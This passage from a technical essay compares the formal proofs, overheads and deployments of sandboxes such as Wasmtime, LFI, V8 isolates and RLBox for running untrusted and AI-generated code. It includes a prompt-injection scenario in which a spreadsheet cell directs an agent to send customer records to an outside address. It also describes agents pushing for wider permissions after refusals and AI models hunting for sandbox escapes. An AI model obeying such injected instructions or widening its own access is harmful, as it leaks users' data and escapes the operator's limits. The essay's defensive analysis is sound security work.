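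EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these theorems cover 239 test programs, which pass data to the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB. Within a model of RISC-V and Linux, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. No theorem proves that a whole library is safe, and a library function that none of the test programs calls has no proof.

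For some hosts, such proofs could be an alternative to a sandbox. If a C library that Firefox now sandboxes were proved free of memory errors, Firefox would have less need to sandbox it. This works only for code the host knows in advance, not for a plugin from an unknown source loaded while the program is running.

### What Wasmtime would add

A proof of all of Wasmtime would be far longer than SafeJIT's, but length alone no longer rules it out. At SafeJIT's ratio of 75 lines of proof per line of code, Cranelift would need 15 million lines of proof; at xv6's ratio, it would need 48 million. Claude wrote more than that for the 123 libraries, although those proofs did not have to combine into one theorem.

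Some parts of Wasmtime resemble code that agents have already verified. Its Winch compiler translates a program in a single pass, much like SafeJIT's compiler. Wasmtime also has to place generated code in memory and make it executable, and its host functions make system calls that a contract can describe. Wasm removes a major difficulty because its values have fixed types, so the compiler does not have to guess them. However, V8 makes guesses about indirect calls in Wasm, so verifying it would also require a proof of deoptimisation.

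SafeJIT's agents could shape the engine to suit the proof, for example by compiling each code generator separately so that changing one did not affect the machine code of the others. Wasmtime's developers did not write it with such a proof in mind, but existing code can be verified without being redesigned. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in xv6 apart from fixing bugs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the unmodified code of libsignal, which implements the Signal messaging protocol, at the level of ARM64 machine code. Its proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people must trust, nearly 20 times as many as in WaVe.

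Progress on a large existing runtime has been slower. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy the functions of the standard Python interpreter into Lean, test the copies against the original and prove theorems about them. By November 2026, accepted work covered 16% of the whole and 10% of the interpreter's core. It had also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The theorems apply to the Lean copies, and only tests connect those to the C code, so even the finished parts are a weaker result than SafeJIT's.

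Optimisation would probably be the hardest part of Wasmtime to verify. SafeJIT's compiler discards most type information wherever two paths through a program meet, which keeps the proof local, but Cranelift's mid-end and register allocator work on whole functions. Ebner expects adding the missing language features to be routine, but an optimising compiler to take much more effort. One way to reduce that effort is to verify a checker instead of the optimiser, as SafeJIT in effect does with its loop guesses. Cranelift's checker for register allocation could be used this way, but it would make compilation much slower.

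Wasmtime also runs guests on several threads, while SafeJIT has only one. The xv6 proof shows that agents can reason about shared memory on several cores, but the researchers had to design the method in detail and write about three times as much text in prompts as in their paper.

The choice of processor also affects how much work the proof takes. SafeJIT's proof needed 87 lemmas to describe the RISC-V instructions it uses and 474 for x86-64. The proof of the x86-64 JIT compiler is also twice as long as the RISC-V one, even though the x86-64 compiler does less optimisation. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) also describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V. That project proved a theorem about a complete Linux process running an x86-64 program with glibc, the usual Linux C library. SafeJIT avoids glibc by including a small library of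 its own.

Finally, Wasmtime changes constantly, and any change can break a proof about the compiled program. Even a small edit to xv6 can move addresses and alter instructions throughout the executable. Agents repaired the whole xv6 proof within several hours of each recompilation, which would be quick enough for Wasmtime's monthly major releases. But Cranelift alone is about 30 times the size of xv6. If repair time grew in proportion, each repair would take several days, which is too long to delay an urgent security fix.

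## How good a host are these sandboxes for third-party and AI-generated code?

Browsers and cloud services run untrusted code in Wasm and SFI sandboxes every day, and since 2025 several companies have offered such sandboxes for code that AI agents write or download. None of these products has a proof that covers everything confining the untrusted code.

### Libraries in Firefox and Android

Firefox confines six third-party libraries by default, according to Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*. The libraries handle fonts, audio, spelling and XML. The build process compiles each one to Wasm, translates the Wasm to C with wasm2c and links the result into the browser. Neither wasm2c nor the C compiler that processes its output has been proved correct.

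The libraries are not malicious, so an attacker needs one bug to take control of a library and another to escape the sandbox. Mozilla offered in *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) to pay researchers who found a sandbox escape, even without a bug in a library.

RLBox, the framework that connects the browser to these libraries, gives every value that comes out of a sandbox a "tainted" C++ type. In an example from Yedidia and Garfinkel's *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, a programmer who passes a tainted image size to a copying function gets a compiler error until they write a check. This helps against a library that returns a false size, though the compiler can't verify that the check is a good one.

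Some builds of Firefox, including all those for big-endian processors, skip the Wasm step and run the same libraries as native code with no isolation.

Android has a larger problem of the same kind. Yedidia and Garfinkel count about half of its 123 million lines of open-source code as third-party native code. Android normally runs media codecs in a separate process, which adds roughly 50% overhead to audio encoding, according to Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues, in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android 16 even better at streaming music* (2025) reports that Android 16 added support for running codecs in the app's own process, which saves power but gives a compromised codec access to the app.

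LFI would confine a codec while keeping it in the app's process. The Android 17 source tree contains both the *LFI Verifier*, a binary checker, and the *LFI Runtime*. The source tree alone does not show which libraries on a phone use them.

LFI has the strongest proof of all these deployments. Sotoudeh and Yedidia proved the ARM64 checker sound for full isolation, but in a version that reserved different registers. Android's checker can also check x86-64 code or confine only writes, but the proof doesn't cover either use.

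The runtime has not been formally verified, and it can break the isolation that the checker is meant to ensure. Its command-line tool runs the checker only if the user requests it. By default, the tool also gives the guest access to the host's whole file system, a setting meant for testing. The designers plan to ship Android with a very short, fixed list of permitted system calls, which should be easy to audit.

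### Customers' code in the cloud

Fastly compiles its customers' programs to Wasm and creates a new instance for each request, according to Fastly's *Compute*. For customers who write JavaScript, Fastly runs the whole JavaScript engine inside the Wasm sandbox, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the engine is still confined by Wasm.

Fastly uses Cranelift to generate machine code, so on ARM64 machines it benefits from the partial proofs of Cranelift's lowering rules. The rest of the evidence comes from testing. Hickey, Fallin and Escandor-O'Keefe, in *Cranelift vetted for secure sandboxing in Compute@Edge*, describe fuzzing that compares the results of compiled programs with those of an interpreter, and an audit by the security firm Atredis Partners. The audit found the design and implementation sound, but it took place while Fastly still used Lucet, years before the faulty ARM64 rule entered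 Cranelift.

Cloudflare separates its customers with isolates, which are instances of the V8 engine. In March 2026 it opened a beta of Dynamic Workers, which let a running program load newly written code into a fresh isolate. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) presents this as a way to run code from AI agents. The app builder Zite uses Dynamic Workers for millions of executions a day.

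No isolation proof covers V8, but the engine has its own form of SFI, the heap sandbox, which keeps most JavaScript objects in a region of 1 TiB ($2^{40}$ bytes). These objects refer to each other by 40-bit offsets and to anything outside the region by an index into a protected table, so an attacker who corrupts an object cannot use it to specify an address outside the region.

The weak point is trusted code that reads corrupted objects. In *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025) altered values as trusted code loaded them from the sandbox's memory, and found 19 security bugs. Some involved an unchecked size that let data overrun a buffer outside the sandbox.

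Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare compensates with further layers of isolation and installs V8's security fixes within hours.

### Tools for AI agents

Microsoft's Wassette lets an agent download Wasm programs as tools and run them on Wasmtime. The agent calls them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to use external tools. In the example from Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025), a user who asks for a summary of a web page first approves the download of a tool that fetches pages, then approves its access to that one website. According to a copy of the project's README on Gitpedia, Wassette is not ready for production.

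Hyperlight Wasm runs Wasmtime inside a very small virtual machine that has memory and a processor but no operating system or devices. According to Microsoft's *Hyperlight Wasm*, a guest that escaped from Wasmtime would still have to escape from the virtual machine. When Microsoft announced the project in March 2025, it did not yet support Arm processors, so its guests ran on x86-64, for which Cranelift has hardly any proofs.

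Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, took a simpler approach for plugins and agents in his data tool Datasette. He compiled MicroPython, a small Python interpreter, to Wasm and ran it on Wasmtime. He asked GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded when he wrote. One model's failure is weak evidence that Wasmtime is secure, because other models had found two critical escapes in it that spring. Willison recommends the package only to people willing to take a significant risk.

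All three products depend on Wasmtime's unproved runtime, and each adds host functions or permission checks that nobody has verified either.

### Start-up time, compatibility and what must be trusted

Most people who run AI-generated code use containers, according to Varda and colleagues. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's Linux kernel. The table compares containers and virtual machines with the lighter sandboxes. The start-up times for isolates and containers come from Varda and colleagues, and the rest come from Microsoft (2024).

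| Sandbox | Start-up time | What it can run | Trusted to confine the guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime | under 0.03 ms | Programs compiled to Wasm | Cranelift and the runtime |
| Hyperlight | 1 to 2 ms | Programs built for it, including Wasmtime and its guests | Hypervisor and Hyperlight's host library |
| V8 isolate | a few ms | JavaScript and Wasm | V8 |
| Ordinary virtual machine, optimised | over 120 ms | Nearly any program, with its own operating system | Hypervisor and virtual devices |
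| Container | hundreds of ms | Linux programs | The host's Linux kernel |

These are the companies' own figures for products they want to promote, and they do not all measure the same thing. Lumenize's *Running untrusted code on Cloudflare* gives two to three seconds for Cloudflare's containers, which it classifies as Linux virtual machines.

Google's gVisor is between a container and a virtual machine. It puts its own kernel, written in Go, between the guest program and the host's Linux kernel, so the guest's system calls don't go straight to the host. Most Linux programs run on it unchanged, but system calls take longer.

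With LFI, the host must trust the runtime, a disassembler and a checker of about 400 lines, but not the compiler. The checker and disassembler are the smallest replacement for a trusted compiler among these sandboxes. LFI can run most C, C++ and assembly code after recompilation. However, LLVM has not yet implemented the x86-64 rewrites for memory accesses and jumps, so its standard tools cannot produce sandboxed code for that processor.

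Much of the start-up advantage disappears once the guest needs a language and its libraries. Cloudflare's *Python Workers redux* reports the time to start Python and load three common packages:

- 1.027 seconds on Cloudflare, which runs Python as Wasm through Pyodide;
- 2.502 seconds on Amazon's Lambda, without its optional snapshot feature;
- 3.069 seconds on Google's Cloud Run.

An empty sandbox has a hundredfold startup advantage, but with packages loaded the advantage is only two to three times. Even that depends on a snapshot of linear memory taken after the packages have loaded. Without the snapshot, startup on Cloudflare takes around 10 seconds.

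Snapshots also create a risk that isolation proofs do not cover. Every program restored from the same snapshot starts with the same random-number state, so two customers' programs could generate the same random token. Cloudflare prevents this by reseeding the generator before each program handles a request.

### What the guest pays while it runs

Yedidia and Garfinkel found that LFI slowed SPEC 2017, a standard set of demanding programs, by 6.9% on an Apple M2 and 7.1% on an AMD processor. They report a 37.5% slowdown for wasm2c on the same suite on ARM64.

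The two ARM64 figures come from separate tests, so they are not perfectly comparable. They may not cover the same programs, since Wasm cannot run everything that LFI can. LFI's designers also give other figures for Wasm. An older README from the LFI project puts the overhead of Wasm compilers at "upwards of 20%", and Yedidia and colleagues say LFI's overhead is three to ten times lower than that of three Wasm systems. Given LFI's 7% overhead, that would put Wasm's between 21% and 70%. Wasm clearly has the higher overhead, but the size of the gap depends on the compiler and the programs.

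Part of the gap comes from the Wasm standard, which requires out-of-bounds memory accesses to trap and so rules out LFI's low-overhead masking. Wasm also cannot use hand-written assembly, which makes up 234,001 lines, or 85%, of the video decoder dav1d. LFI can sandbox all of this assembly, and it slowed the decoder by 6.58% on a Pixel 9 phone. The slowdown for decoding audio with libopus was 10.77%. Confining only writes reduced these slowdowns to 1.93% and 2.92%.

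Whether software isolation is faster than a separate process depends on how long each call lasts. On a Pixel 7, a call into an LFI sandbox took 23 nanoseconds, and a switch between processes took 6,807. A call to another process needs at least two switches, or 13.6 microseconds. If LFI slows the guest by 7%, the two methods cost the same when a call does $W$ of work, with

$$0.07\,W + 0.023\ \mu\text{s} = 13.6\ \mu\text{s}, \qquad W \approx 194\ \mu\text{s}$$

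This is only a rough estimate because the 7% comes from a different processor and the process figure excludes data copying. A one-microsecond call to a font library should clearly stay in the same process. But if Wasm slows a five-second script by 37.5%, the customer waits almost 1.9 seconds longer, whereas a small virtual machine would start in an eighth of a second. The lighter sandbox is still useful to an operator that runs thousands of scripts at once, because a container can take hundreds of megabytes of memory, while an isolate takes a few.

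### An agent analyses a customer's file

Suppose a customer uploads a file of sales records and asks which products are selling worse than last year. An agent writes a Python script to find out. One cell of the file contains an instruction to send the records to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that a language model reads. If the model follows it, the script is hostile even though the customer and the operator are both honest.

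To run a Python script, the sandbox needs a Python interpreter. The script is only data to the interpreter, so a host can compile or check the interpreter once and reuse it for every script.

The script will probably also need numpy, a numerical library partly written in C. MicroPython won't help because it offers only a small part of Python's own standard library. Pyodide can load numpy, but according to 2024 advice that Willison quotes, it runs only in a browser or in Node.js, where its JavaScript bridge can expose the server. In principle, LFI could run the ordinary Python interpreter and numpy's C code, but LLVM's version of LFI supports only static linking, so the operator would have to build numpy and any similar library into the interpreter beforehand.

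Memory may determine which sandbox is suitable. A 60 MB text file can take several times as much memory once Python turns it into objects. Cloudflare's isolates have 128 MB, according to Lumenize, and its containers have up to 12 GB. An LFI sandbox has 4 GiB for code and data together.

The script should be able to read this one file, write its result somewhere and use a limited amount of processor time and memory. It needs no network access. The table lists what a hostile script might try under these rules and what protects against each attempt.

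| Attempted harm | Relevant proof | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's data in the host's memory | LFI's checker on ARM64, vWasm, and part of Cranelift | Separate process or virtual machine |
| Open a neighbouring file such as ../other.csv | WaVe | Give the sandbox a copy of the one file and nothing else |
| Send the records to an outside server | WaVe, if the server is not on the permitted list | Provide no network functions |
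| Overwrite the customer's own file | None | Keep the original outside the sandbox |
| Learn secrets from timing | None | Keep secrets in another process |
| Run forever | None | Limit on time or instructions |
| Report a false total | None | Check the result |

The proofs in the first three rows are for different systems. No product combines a verified checker or compiler with verified host functions, so operators today have to rely mostly on the right-hand column.

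Two further harms arise outside the sandbox. The first comes through the agent that reads the script's output. If the agent can send email, the script can print the customer's records with an instruction to mail them. The agent may do so with its own permissions, even though the script never used the network.

The second comes from reusing a sandbox. Willison's package can keep the interpreter running between calls so that an agent's variables survive. This is convenient within one conversation, but if the operator gives the same interpreter to the next customer, that customer's script can read the previous customer's data from linear memory without escaping the sandbox. Varda and colleagues warn that operators are tempted to reuse containers this way when they start slowly. A sandbox that starts in under a millisecond makes it practical to discard each one after a single task.

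### Does faster bug-finding make proofs worth more?

AI has made sandbox escapes easier to find, as the search of Wasmtime in spring 2026 showed. Attackers can run such searches too, and one flaw in a popular engine exposes every host that uses that engine. Testing and patching remove flaws one at a time, and hosts remain exposed until they install each fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone searches for them.

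This argument is stronger for AI-generated code. An operator that runs millions of new scripts a day cannot have people read them, so the isolation guarantee has to hold for any guest. The isolation proofs cover any guest, including code from an agent that is acting against its operator.

But an attacker may not need to escape the sandbox if the guest already has enough permissions. Wassette denies access by default and asks the user about each website, yet its announcement suggests telling a stuck agent, "please fix the permission errors". An agent that treats a refusal as an error to fix will ask for wider access, and a busy user may well agree.

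Better interfaces can reduce this risk without a formal proof. Cloudflare lets the host add passwords and access keys to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so generated code cannot read or leak them. Varda and colleagues also recommend offering a few specific functions, such as reading and posting in one chat room, because general web requests are hard to filter correctly. A developer could probably verify an interface that small with WaVe's method.

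Compatibility is another objection. Some generated code needs a native library that nobody has ported to Wasm, or a graphics processor (GPU) for machine learning. GPU programs rely on the manufacturer's native driver, so a Wasm host would have to provide its own functions for GPU access, and these would be large and hard to verify. For such jobs, operators will mostly use containers or virtual machines, regardless of how much of the Wasm runtime has been verified.

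Two unverified barriers may also be enough. Hyperlight Wasm and Fastly's JavaScript service both require an attacker to break two different pieces of software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance each year of breaking the inner barrier, an independent 10% chance of breaking the outer one, and a 5% chance of doing harm through granted permissions. The total risk is

$$1 - 0.95 \times (1 - 0.1 \times 0.1) \approx 6\%$$

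A perfect proof of the inner barrier would lower the total risk to 5%, while halving the risk from permissions would lower it to 3.5%. If AI raises the chance of breaking each barrier to 50%, the total becomes 29%. The proof would then lower it to 5%, but halving the risk from permissions would lower it only to 27%.

The value of a proof depends heavily on how often attackers can break both barriers, and also on whether the barriers fail independently. They don't if a host function is at fault, because both barriers let permitted file requests through by design. Hyperlight Wasm had no ready-made WASI functions when Microsoft announced it, so each operator had to write its own, and a mistake there would defeat both barriers.

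The calculation also overstates the benefit of proofs, since no deployed sandbox has a perfect one. An operator that runs a few long Python jobs can put each in its own virtual machine and focus on permissions. The case for verification is much stronger for a service like Fastly's, where one escape could expose many customers whose code runs in the same process, and for a phone that calls a codec thousands of times a minute.
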